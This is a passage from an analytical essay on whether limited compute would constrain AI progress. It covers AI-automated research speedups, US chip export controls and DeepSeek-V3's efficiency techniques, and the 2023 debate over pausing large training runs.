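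Forethought also finds the ceilings implausibly low. Abundant AI researchers could improve every part of the software, stop failing experiments early and learn more from small ones, so it considers a maximum speedup below tenfold implausible and one below 30-fold somewhat implausible. It settles on a ρ between −0.2 and 0. This judgement is reasonable, but it infers ρ from a guess about the maximum speedup, which ρ was supposed to predict.

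Its overall estimate is a 10–40% chance that effective training compute could grow at least 100,000-fold in under a year on existing hardware. If effective compute tripled each year, the same growth would take more than ten years.

### An attempt to measure it

Data from AI companies would be better than data from factories. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, collected 27 company-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over this period. If a company can easily replace labour with compute, it should have bought far more compute per researcher:

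ln(compute ÷ researchers) = constant + σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute)

The slope σ is estimated at 2.58, which implies that when wages double relative to the price of compute, a company uses about six times as much compute per researcher. Any σ above 1 means that ρ is positive, so a fixed stock of chips would put no upper limit on the pace of research.

Whitfill and Wu then replaced research compute with the number of near-frontier experiments it could run, calculated as research compute divided by the compute of the largest training runs. The cost of such experiments rose faster than wages. This version gives an estimate for σ of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, labour and experiments are perfect complements, and extra researchers achieve nothing unless the number of experiments grows too.

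Data from the same companies give opposite answers, depending on what counts as an input. Whitfill and Wu don't claim to know which version is right. If σ is above 1, their model allows a software intelligence explosion as long as research doesn't run into diminishing returns too quickly. If σ is below 1, an explosion requires improvements to become easier to find as algorithms get better, which they consider fairly implausible.

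The data can't settle the matter. Nobody outside the companies knows how much compute went into research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always one third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This weakens the second version in particular, because it amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, when that number is supposed to be an input. Training compute also appears on both sides of the equation, which probably helps explain why the equation accounts for 98% of the variation. The staff numbers include people who don't do research, and the wage figures for some companies come from job advertisements.

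### AI models as researchers

All the company data comes from years when people did nearly all the research. AI models can now supply some of the labour, which tests the formula in a new way.

An early example from 2025 is AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which language models propose and test changes to programs. According to Whitfill and Wu, its improvements cut the training time of Google's language models by 1%. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, that equals about three days of progress. The saving was small, but AlphaEvolve found it in software that Google's specialists had already worked on.

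Later models have done far better on a controlled test. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company gives each new Claude model a program that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the program as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. If the arithmetic stayed the same, a 52-fold speedup implies that the original program used less than 2% of the hardware's speed. A leading developer's training code isn't nearly that inefficient, so the test shows that the models have become more skilled but doesn't show how much computation they could save in a large run.

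Anthropic also gave a team of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents designed all the experiments. With 800 combined hours of work and $18,000 of compute, they closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best possible result. Two people had closed 23% in about a week. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models. Anthropic says that running an experiment now takes almost no human time but still uses compute.

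The news site Infobae reports that, according to Anthropic's R&D automation index, Claude has led 26% of the company's AI research and development since August 2026 and taken part in more than 90% of it. If the 26% took no time and the other 74% took as long as before, the work as a whole would be only 1.35 times as fast. Most of any larger speedup must therefore come from the work in which Claude assists people.

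Human work, like chips, can be a bottleneck. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a set of tasks, some of which only people can do, and each of which can hold back the others. In this model, smarter AI systems take over more of the tasks, while more efficient ones only do their existing tasks with less compute. The model leaves out the compute needed for experiments, so it can't show whether human work or chips would limit progress first.

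### METR's investigation at Anthropic

Between August and October 2026, METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. METR had expected no large acceleration, because research has diminishing returns and depends on growing compute, so a large speedup would require a remarkable increase in some other input. But it concluded that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, at least on well-specified tasks.

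The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had earlier published a figure of 1.7. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's figure is higher because it includes unreleased models. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the tests are analysed, and drops to 1.4 if models from other companies are included.

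METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current speedup to AI but thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. One likely cause is the spread of reasoning models. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures and attributed it to reasoning models.

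Employees' own estimates are much higher. Users of Anthropic's best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express. METR treats these informal polls as very weak evidence.

Even accurate answers would overstate the effect on progress, because faster researchers still have to wait for experiments. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* examines an earlier poll, in which the median answer was fourfold, and considers a true fourfold speedup of all labour very unlikely. Its author, Ryan Greenblatt, guessed about 1.55-fold in the version on LessWrong. Greenblatt also proposed a simple model of the effect on research:

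software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

This is the earlier production function with ρ at 0 and slightly different weights. With compute unchanged, 1.55 times as much labour gives 1.27 times the progress. Doubling progress takes 3.5 times as much labour, which matches METR's (2026) guess in a July note on researchers' productivity. A true 12-fold increase would make progress almost four times as fast, which is outside METR's range for Anthropic. So either the employees exaggerate, or the gains apply to only part of their work.

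METR saw no evidence that a shortage of compute, data or new algorithms would hold Anthropic back over the next twelve months. It has little confidence in this finding because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation. The finding also concerns a company that keeps adding chips, so it gives no direct evidence about what would happen if the supply stopped.

Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR lists reasons its estimate could be wrong in either direction. The capability index covers tasks whose results are easy to verify, and Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster by comparison. But further automation could speed up research again, and some growth rates have risen recently.

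### Did the speedup need more chips?

Training compute is only part of the compute a developer uses for research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy more compute for their experiments. Accounting for growth in experiment compute lowers the share of the acceleration attributed to AI from METR's estimate of 80% to less than half.

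In Greenblatt's formula, progress becomes twice as fast if AI doubles the available labour and the company also doubles its compute for experiments. If the number of chips stays fixed, the same increase in labour makes progress only 1.46 times as fast. Someone who credited the whole doubling to AI would therefore expect too much from AI during a freeze. Tadepalli concludes that regulation should restrict research compute, not only the size of training runs.

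Anthropic's experience doesn't rule out the strict version of the bottleneck in Whitfill and Wu's data either. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, while its spending on compute grew rapidly. It could probably afford a growing number of experiments near the size of its largest runs, so its researchers may have had extra labour and extra experiments at the same time.

OpenAI attributes the steep fall in its pretraining loss in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and a smaller part to automation, though AI has already made meaningful contributions to the design of its newest models. This is compatible with METR's findings, because METR studied a different company and measured capabilities instead of loss. OpenAI's account suggests that a developer can speed up sharply without AI doing most of the work, and that chips contributed to OpenAI's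 speedup.

Pachocki expects this to change, possibly suddenly. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year when a new model began to solve one after another. Pachocki thinks a similar run of discoveries in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027. He acknowledges that the comparison is weakened by deep learning's greater reliance on experiments. A mathematician can check a proof without training a model. But researchers have missed simple ideas in deep learning for years, and a model that found such ideas would need compute only to test them.

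### How fast software could move on a fixed stock of chips

METR's estimate covers all progress in capabilities, including that from larger training runs. Ho and colleagues' index can be used to estimate how much progress would remain without larger runs. On that index, the best models gained about 0.55 points a year, 0.30 from algorithms and 0.25 from compute. If the total has doubled to 1.1 and compute still contributes 0.25, algorithms now contribute 0.85, almost three times as much as before. A developer whose training runs stopped growing would then still improve its models about one and a half times as fast as it did before the acceleration.

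The same calculation gives about 0.8 times the old pace with METR's lower figure of 1.3, and about 2.5 times with its upper figure of 3. These numbers are rough, because Anthropic's index and models differ from those in Ho and colleagues' study. They are also probably too high for a production freeze, which would stop growth in compute for experiments as well as for training runs.

The table shows how long researchers would need for a 27-fold gain in efficiency, which takes three years if efficiency triples every year. The last column assumes that improvements become harder to find at the rate estimated for the chess engine Stockfish, where each doubling of efficiency slowed further progress by 28% for the same amount of testing.

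| Initial pace of research | Corresponds to | Time if the pace holds | Time with Stockfish's diminishing returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Half of all innovations lost | 6 years | 14 years |
| 1 | Threefold a year | 3 years | 7 years |
| 3 | METR's central estimate, after the adjustment above | 12 months | 29 months |
| 6 | Unlimited labour, ρ = −0.4 | 6 months | 14 months |
| 32 | Unlimited labour, ρ = −0.2 | 5 weeks | 12 weeks |

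Today's AI models probably put a developer with a fixed stock of chips between the second and third rows. There is good evidence that they speed up research, but some of the measured speedup came from chips the developer wouldn't have under a freeze. AI researchers far more numerous and capable than today's could exhaust the possible software improvements within months, even with a fairly tight bottleneck. The last two rows are limits that real researchers would approach but never reach.

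The rows also hold the amount of labour constant, although better software would increase it. If an AI researcher needs half as much compute to run, the same chips can run twice as many. This feedback could offset the diminishing returns in the last column, at least until the shortage of experiments became the main limit on progress.

AI models that do research need the same chips as experiments. Anthropic already runs more than 30,000 research and engineering agents at once, according to Infobae. In Greenblatt's formula, a developer whose researchers were all AI models would do best by giving them 55% of its research chips and leaving 45% for experiments. Running more AI researchers would then leave fewer chips for experiments, which doesn't happen when a company hires people.

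After researchers find better methods, a developer still has to train a model with them. If researchers took five weeks to find methods that cut the compute needed by a factor of 27, a developer whose previous model took 96 days to train could match it in three and a half days on the same chips. To use the whole saving to make a more capable model, the developer would have to train on those chips for another 96 days.

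## Chinese developers under US chip export controls

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China. Chinese developers have had fewer and slower chips than their American rivals, so the controls are a rough natural experiment in developing large models on restricted hardware. The experiment is imperfect because the rules changed repeatedly, American chips kept reaching Chinese companies by other routes, and those companies could learn from American ones that faced no such limits.

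### What the controls covered

In August 2022, American officials privately told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell China its two leading AI chips, the A100 and the H100, according to The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025). The full rules followed on 7 October. Caixin's *Export Restriction Timeline* (2025) lists chipmaking equipment and supercomputer products among the other goods the rules covered.

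Nvidia then made the H800 for the Chinese market. It does arithmetic as fast as an H100 in the formats AI uses, but it stayed within the limits because the links between chips in the same server are less than half as fast. The US government closed this loophole in October 2023. The new rules covered all processors with the same basic designs, so vendors had to get special licences or slow their chips down, according to Built In's *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China*. Nvidia could still sell the H20, which the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes as about a sixth as powerful as the H200, an improved H100.

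Since then, Washington has loosened some rules and tightened others, and Beijing has added its own restrictions. Nvidia said in July 2025 that it would resume H20 sales after an interruption, but Beijing soon reportedly barred Chinese firms from buying the chip, according to GPS Daily's *The US-China chip war in dates*. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes how the US Commerce Department eased licensing for the H200 in January 2026. Beijing again told its AI companies to hold off on buying the chip, this time to protect Chinese chipmakers, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*.

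Until late 2026, Chinese companies could legally rent chips they were not allowed to buy, as long as the chips were in another country. A rule of 16 November 2026 restricts this. Exporters now need a licence for chips bound for any data centre that they know will give a Chinese-owned company more than a set amount of computing power (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). The limit is about 750 H100s' worth, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Data centres that already serve such companies have 90 days to get a licence, so the rule has barely taken effect.

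### How far apart the two countries are in compute

*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack 2026), a Forethought essay, estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China. Other estimates differ, partly because they count different things. A 2025 Federal Reserve analysis, cited in the journal Just Security, gives the United States 74% of the world's high-end AI compute and China 14%, a ratio of about five to one. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, compares only the leading AI developers and finds a 16-fold US lead, even counting the chips that Chinese developers rent abroad.

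Parrack estimates that a leading American company has only about 3.5 times as much compute as a Chinese counterpart. Parrack thinks this might make the American company's research 1.9 times as fast, since doubling the number of experiments doesn't double the rate of discovery. Greenblatt's formula for software progress gives almost the same answer, 1.8, if the two companies have equal labour.

The controls may explain only a minority of the gap in compute. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* tentatively estimates that they make compute about 60% more expensive for Chinese companies, which also spent about a quarter as much on AI chips as American companies in 2025. Together these factors would give a 6.4-fold difference in compute, with the smaller budgets accounting for three quarters of it on a logarithmic scale. But the budgets might have been larger if Chinese companies could have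 bought better chips.

### How DeepSeek-V3 saved compute

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) reports performance comparable to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two of the leading American models that year. DeepSeek pretrained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens in less than two months, using 2,048 H800 chips. At six operations per active parameter per token, pretraining took 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a thirtieth of a 10²⁶ FLOP run.

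V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, but each token uses only 37 billion of them. In most layers, the network scores 256 experts for each token and sends the token to the eight highest-scoring ones, plus one expert that every token uses. An ordinary network with as many parameters would need 18 times as many operations.

Such a network can overuse a few experts, and the other chips then have to wait for the chips that hold those experts. Developers usually discourage this with a penalty during training, but a strong penalty makes the model worse at predicting text. DeepSeek instead adds an adjustable number to each expert's score. After every training step it lowers the number for overloaded experts and raises it for underused ones. The adjustment affects which experts the network picks, but not how much weight their outputs get.

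V3 also needs much less memory when it writes text. A standard Transformer stores two lists of numbers, called keys and values, for every earlier token in every attention head. V3 first compresses the token's internal representation, h, into a much shorter list, c, and can reconstruct the rest from that:

c = W₁ × h

keys = W₂ × c, values = W₃ × c

The model learns the matrices W₁, W₂ and W₃ during training. It has to store only c and a small record of the token's position. According to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), this cuts the stored data by up to 93.3%, or about 15-fold. Each head still gets its own keys and values, unlike in multi-query attention.

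DeepSeek did most of the matrix multiplications with 8-bit numbers, which in theory doubles their speed compared with 16-bit numbers. An 8-bit format covers a narrow range, so programs normally rescale a whole matrix to fit its largest entry. One very large entry then pushes the others so close to zero that rounding erases most of the differences between them. DeepSeek therefore rescaled small groups separately, using groups of 128 numbers for the data passing through the network and blocks of 128 by 128 for the parameters.

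A second problem was that the chips' 8-bit circuits keep only about 14 bits of precision when they add up products. In a test with sums of 4,096 products, the error reached nearly 2%. DeepSeek solved this by moving the running total to more precise circuits after every 128 products. In trials on two smaller models, the loss stayed within 0.25% of the loss with 16-bit training.

Communication was the largest engineering problem. DeepSeek spread the experts over 64 chips in eight servers, and moving tokens between them took about as long as the calculations, so chips that alternated between the two would have calculated only about half the time. DeepSeek wrote a schedule, DualPipe, that handles two batches of text at once, so the chips can calculate with one batch while the other batch's tokens are moving. Overlapping the two completely would nearly double the speed. However, this required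 setting aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units for communication alone.

The links within a server carried 160 gigabytes a second, while those between servers carried only 50. DeepSeek therefore limited each token to four servers. The token crossed the slower links once per server, and the faster links then carried it to the right experts within that server.

### Which choices answered the controls

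The table separates the H800's particular weakness from limits that every developer faces.

| Choice | Limit it eases | Useful on unrestricted chips? |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | Arithmetic | Yes |
| Compressed attention memory | Memory | Yes |
| 8-bit training | Arithmetic and memory | Yes |
| Overlapping calculation and communication | Links between servers | Yes |
| At most four servers per token | Links between servers | Yes |
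| Not splitting single multiplications across chips | Links within a server | Less so |

Only the technique in the last row is clearly a response to the export rules. Many developers split each large matrix multiplication across several chips, which then have to exchange results constantly. The H800's links within each server make these exchanges slow, and DeepSeek saved enough memory elsewhere to avoid splitting the multiplications. The links between servers were as fast as in a typical H100 cluster, so an American company training the same model would also have had good reason to hide the traffic between servers. Nvidia was already building support for 8-bit training with small groups of numbers rescaled separately into its next chips, Blackwell, which it designed mainly for customers outside China.

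DeepSeek-V3 was cheap to train mainly because it needed few operations, not because DeepSeek's engineers got unusual speed out of their chips. Dividing the operations by the chip-hours gives about 34% of the H800's top speed with 16-bit numbers, or about 17% of its top speed with 8-bit numbers. Good engineering brought utilisation close to ordinary levels, even though the chips were weaker and the model required a lot of communication between them.

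### The 2.8 million chip-hours

DeepSeek reported 2.664 million H800-hours for pretraining, 119,000 for training the model to handle longer texts and 5,000 for post-training. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, the total of 2.788 million hours costs $5.576 million. After DeepSeek's next model made the company famous in January 2025, many people took this figure as the price of catching up with the American leaders, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day.

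DeepSeek had said that the figure covers only the official training run and leaves out earlier research and experiments. The figure also has no entry for training the reasoning model that served as V3's teacher in post-training. The omitted work may have used more compute than the official run. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) finds that two other Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs, as OpenAI does.

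The small size of the final run also explains why the controls couldn't prevent such a model. Its 2.788 million chip-hours would take about five months on 750 chips, roughly the number the November 2026 rule allows a Chinese company to rent in one foreign data centre without a licence. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that controls affect a whole ecosystem more than any single training run. A shortage of chips limits how many experiments a country's developers can run and how many customers they can serve, even if each company can still train one good model.

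### From DeepSeek-V3 to the models of late 2026

Chinese models kept improving without much larger training runs. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in November 2025, took 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, only about 1.3 times as much as DeepSeek's V3 eleven months earlier. It scored 145 on Epoch AI's capability index. OpenAI's GPT-5 had scored 150 three months before, with an estimated 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, though that figure is speculative. If leading models gain 14 points a year, the five-point gap is about four months of progress. K2 Thinking also came out three months later, so it was roughly seven months behind GPT-5, with about a sixteenth of the compute.

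Its successor, Kimi K3, seems to have been about as far behind. CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* reports that a joint American and British government assessment put it about six months behind American models in cyber capabilities. The White House said Moonshot trained K3 on banned American chips in Thailand, with data obtained illicitly from American developers.

The gap between Chinese and US models may now be growing. In late November 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model on Artificial Analysis's index, scored 47, while Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65. Part of the difference comes from a recent change to the index, which added tests on which Chinese models do worse. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests that the gap could reach nine months. Zhipu reportedly delayed releases after losing access to rented chips, and DeepSeek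 is moving its software to chips from the Chinese company Huawei.

### What Chinese developers gain by following

ChinaTalk estimated in December 2026 that following American work cuts Chinese developers' lag from 13–14 months to 6–7. Its author thinks the real lag is about two months longer, because American companies tend to wait longer before releasing their best models.

The estimate starts from IFP's figure of a 16-fold American advantage in compute. Based on how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, IFP calculates that this should put American developers about 13 months ahead. A factor of 16 is four doublings, so each doubling is worth a little over three months. IFP estimates that distillation lets Chinese developers recover 6.5 months, or two doublings, equivalent to having four times as many chips. ChinaTalk raises this estimate slightly to account for other ways of following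 the leaders.

Distillation helps because American companies now spend more than half of their compute on reinforcement learning and related techniques, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. Their models have to find good solutions by trial and error, while a follower can train its model on those solutions. In one DeepSeek experiment, training a small model on 800,000 examples from DeepSeek's strongest model raised its score on a mathematics test from 14.6% to 45.8%. Anthropic reported that five Chinese firms collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months.

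But the benefits of distillation vary by skill. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, argues in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that it can greatly improve a skill for which a developer has no training process of its own, but that most distillation is routine data processing. Anson Ho, who wrote Epoch AI's essay, doubts that it gives tenfold savings across a broad range of abilities. Chinese developers still need to do their own reinforcement learning.

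Followers also need fewer experiments because they can copy proven methods, and they spend less money by waiting. American companies pay high prices for new collections of training tasks, which the sellers often offer to more buyers at lower prices a few months later.

Chinese developers also get US chips despite the controls. Chinese companies bought more than a million Nvidia gaming and design cards in 2026 to use for AI, according to 80,000 Hours, and one smuggling network moved or tried to move at least $160 million worth of chips. Renting was the biggest source. In 2025, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives to train a model on about 300 rented servers. If each server held eight chips, the engineers had about 2,400, more than DeepSeek used for V3.

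All this makes it hard to infer a Chinese model's efficiency from its reported compute. A low figure may reflect a better algorithm, a teacher model that someone else paid to train, experiments the developer didn't have to run, or chips the developer didn't mention.

### Did scarcity make them more efficient?

Scarce compute plausibly changes what developers work on. Ho notes that a company with smaller training runs loses less when a risky method fails, so it can try more methods that might bring large savings. V3's compressed attention memory is the kind of invention we would expect as a result. American agencies have accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, but Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens, Chinese AI labs are tightening* that analysts don't consider this the only explanation for the companies' progress.

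Ho nevertheless expects companies with more compute to find new methods at least as fast as those with less. They can run more experiments, and they pay early-career researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, after adjusting for the cost of living. Most major advances, including the Transformer and reasoning models, came from companies with plenty of chips. American developers also pick up good Chinese ideas, particularly when the models are open, and those ideas then no longer narrow the gap. A ChinaTalk article gives the same reasons for doubting the efficiency explanation.

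Comparing DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, which was built on V3, with OpenAI's o1 gives a rough test of whether chip scarcity made DeepSeek more efficient. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and guesses that o1 took 4 × 10²⁵, assuming that it was built on GPT-4o. V3 came out seven months after GPT-4o. At the median catch-up rate of 16-fold a year, the compute needed would fall fivefold in seven months even without scarcity. The remaining factor of two in the tenfold gap could come from scarcity, distillation or an error in the guess about o1.

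A twofold efficiency gain would still matter in ChinaTalk's comparison, because it is worth about three months, half of what IFP credits to distillation. IFP's evidence is too weak to rule out a gain of that size. But if scarcity made efficiency grow faster every year, Chinese developers should be catching up. Their lag has averaged about seven months since 2023, and the latest evidence suggests a longer one. Anthropic, with far more chips, also credits most of its recent progress to algorithms. It seems more likely that efficiency was rising everywhere, and that scarcity led Chinese developers to pursue certain savings and perhaps gave them a modest one-off gain.

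### If the restriction applied to everyone

The controls left Chinese developers with less compute, but that compute kept growing. Ho tentatively guesses that the overall gap has hardly changed, which would mean that Chinese compute has grown about as fast as American compute. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, developers with a sixteenth as much are about 12 months behind, close to IFP's figure of 13 months, and the delay stays roughly constant as long as the ratio does. If Chinese compute stopped growing entirely but research continued at its old pace, the delay would grow by about seven months a year.

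In a worldwide freeze, nobody would have an unrestricted leader to follow either. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) divides the abilities of Chinese models into those that come from domestic compute, talent and data and those that depend on the United States. A freeze would remove much of the second group. Developers could still copy one another's ideas, but nobody would be using ever more chips to train stronger teacher models. The ChinaTalk figure of 13 to 14 months doesn't describe that situation either, since it is based on the assumption that compute keeps growing in both countries.

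DeepSeek's engineering would carry over more directly. If chip designs stopped improving but factories kept making the old ones, developers would have to build larger clusters to get more compute, and those clusters would spend more of their time on traffic between servers. DualPipe and the four-server limit would become more useful, but only until developers had overlapped nearly all of that traffic with computation.

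## The 2023 debate over pausing large training runs

American export controls limited which chips Chinese developers could buy. A training pause would not restrict chip purchases, but it would stop developers everywhere from using their chips to train larger models. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies, proposed a pause in an open letter that has about 32,000 signatures. The letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), asked all AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to step in if the companies would not.

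The proposed pause was narrow. Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explains that AI research in general and the use of systems already on the market could continue. The signatories also did not ask anyone to stop designing or making chips. No pause followed, but people worried about AI risk began to argue over whether a pause would make things worse.

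### The argument that a pause would backfire

The AI researcher Nora Belrose made the case at length in *AI pause will likely backfire*, an essay from September 2023. With its steps written out, the overhang argument runs roughly as follows:

1. During the pause, chips keep improving and factories keep making them.
2. Researchers keep finding better algorithms, which they can test in smaller runs.
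3. Developers will have at least as much money for training after the pause as they would have had without it.
4. The restriction ends all at once.
5. Developers can quickly turn the accumulated chips, algorithms and money into a much more capable model.
6. A sudden jump in capability is more dangerous than the same progress spread over time, because people have less time to notice and fix what goes wrong.
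7. This extra danger outweighs whatever good the pause did.

How big would the jump be? *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) gives growth rates for an unregulated industry: 1.37-fold a year for the computing power a dollar buys, threefold for algorithmic efficiency in pretraining and 3.5-fold for spending on the largest runs. If all three trends continued during a pause, the first run afterwards could exceed the last one before it by these factors:

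| Length of pause | Cheaper chips | Better algorithms | Bigger budgets | Effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.2 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 3.8 |
| 1 year | 1.4 | 3 | 3.5 | 14 |
| 3 years | 2.6 | 27 | 43 | 3,000 |

Cheaper chips contribute least, although they are what most people mean by a hardware overhang. Bigger budgets contribute most but are also the least certain, because investors may not keep spending more on a technology that nobody is allowed to scale up. With flat budgets, the three-year increase falls from 3,000-fold to 69-fold. One participant in the debate estimated a 32,000-fold increase by assuming that each year chips and software both become four times better and spending doubles, but chips have never improved that fast for long.

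The overhang from a six-month pause would not be very alarming. Many participants in the debate also thought that companies needed more than six months to prepare their next large run anyway, in which case the pause would have had little effect, good or bad. The overhang argument applies mainly to longer pauses. Belrose expects the price-performance of chips to double every two and a half years, as it did from 2006 to 2021. At that rate, AI systems would be 16 times faster after a ten-year pause and 256 times faster after a twenty-year pause.

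### Altman's case for moving early

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had used the same idea a month before the open letter to defend building artificial general intelligence (AGI) soon. He uses "AGI" to mean AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, he wrote that many at OpenAI thought the safest combination was an early AGI and a slow "takeoff", by which he meant the period in which the first AGI gives way to far more powerful systems. Early development seemed to make coordination easier, and it seemed more likely to lead to a slow takeoff because there would be "less of a compute overhang".

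This strategy applies Sandberg's 2010 argument that an early AI would have few spare chips to expand onto. But the computer that trains a model can afterwards run many copies of it, so building AI early doesn't remove that part of the overhang.

Altman's post said that it might at some point be important for the most advanced developers to agree to limit how fast their training compute grows (OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*). The open letter's signatories quoted this and replied that the time had come.

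A year later, the Wall Street Journal reported that Altman was trying to raise up to $7 trillion to make more AI chips. Hanna Dohmen, an analyst at CSET, pointed out in GZERO Media's *Sam Altman’s wish on a $7 trillion star* that this was more than the size of the entire semiconductor industry. The journalist Garrison Lovely objected in Obsolete's *Sam Altman’s Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI’s Safety Strategy* that a huge increase in the supply of compute would enlarge the overhang Altman claimed to worry about. Even 1% of the money would nearly have doubled the previous year's spending on chipmaking equipment. Daniel (2024), in *Sam Altman’s $7 trillion AI chip dream has him rounding on critics*, reports that Altman publicly answered critics by saying people could either work to secure the future or write newsletters about why it would fail, which does not address Lovely's objection.

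The leading developers don't hold most of the world's chips, so whoever built AGI could still buy or rent many more. Lovely's objection looks right to that extent, even though a defender could say that more chips bring AGI forward and that a company which uses every new chip at once leaves none idle. The objection has grown more relevant since. In a later comment on the article, Lovely notes that OpenAI secured up to $1.5 trillion in compute deals in 2025.

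In *Press Play To Continue*, Leicht, like Altman, holds that there is little or no compute overhang today because researchers have made the necessary breakthroughs about as early as the hardware allowed. This is plausible if overhang means idle chips, but less so if it includes inefficient software, since researchers keep finding ways to get the same results with a fraction of the compute.

### Would developers catch up?

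Stein-Perlman's *Cruxes for overhang* (2023) breaks the dispute into separate questions, including what happens to growth after a restriction ends. To see how much the answer matters, suppose the largest training run normally grows fivefold a year and a pause keeps it at the same size for two years. The table gives the size of the largest run as a multiple of its size when the pause began.

| Time since the pause began | No pause | Growth resumes at the old rate | Developers recover half the lost time | Developers catch up fully |
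|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years (pause ends) | 25 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 years | 125 | 5 | 25 | 125 |
| 4 years | 625 | 25 | 125 | 625 |

On a logarithmic graph, all the paused lines are flat for two years. If growth then resumes at the old rate, the largest run grows fivefold in the first year after the pause, and the line climbs parallel to the original but stays two years behind it. If developers catch up fully, the largest run grows 125-fold in that first year, and the line rises steeply until it meets the original.

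The answer also affects another objection to pausing, that a careful developer who stops alone gives away its lead. Stein-Perlman points out that the developer keeps its lead if it can catch up to where it would have been, but not if it resumes at the old rate. The two objections therefore conflict, because the more likely a pause is to end in a jump, the less of its lead the developer loses in the long run. A rival might still do something irreversible in the meantime.

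To test the catch-up view, Stein-Perlman asks how much weaker GPT-4 would have been if it had been trained in 2018 with the same amount of compute. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a run using methods from four years earlier would have done only as well as one using the newer methods and about 1/81 of the compute. Researchers would keep working on algorithms during a pause, but they could not test their methods in runs larger than the limit. The 2020 advice on model size, for example, did little harm in small runs but would have wasted most of the compute in much larger ones. Developers who jump several sizes at once will probably make similar mistakes and need some time to correct them.

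AI progress also leads to further progress, and a pause would interrupt this feedback. Stein-Perlman lists AI tools that speed up research, revenue that pays for larger runs, and excitement that attracts investors and researchers, all of which would grow more slowly without new models. Frightening capabilities could slow progress by turning the public against AI, but he expects the feedback to favour progress on balance, which makes a full catch-up after a pause even less realistic.

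A pause might also enlarge the jump by changing which methods researchers look for. A commenter on Stein-Perlman's post argued that researchers who can't count on more compute would look for different and more radical ways to save it, and that some of these methods might work even better in large runs. Stein-Perlman doubted this because he saw no reason why companies would neglect such methods today. If he is wrong, a pause would produce some algorithms sooner than unrestricted growth would.

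### How would the restriction end?

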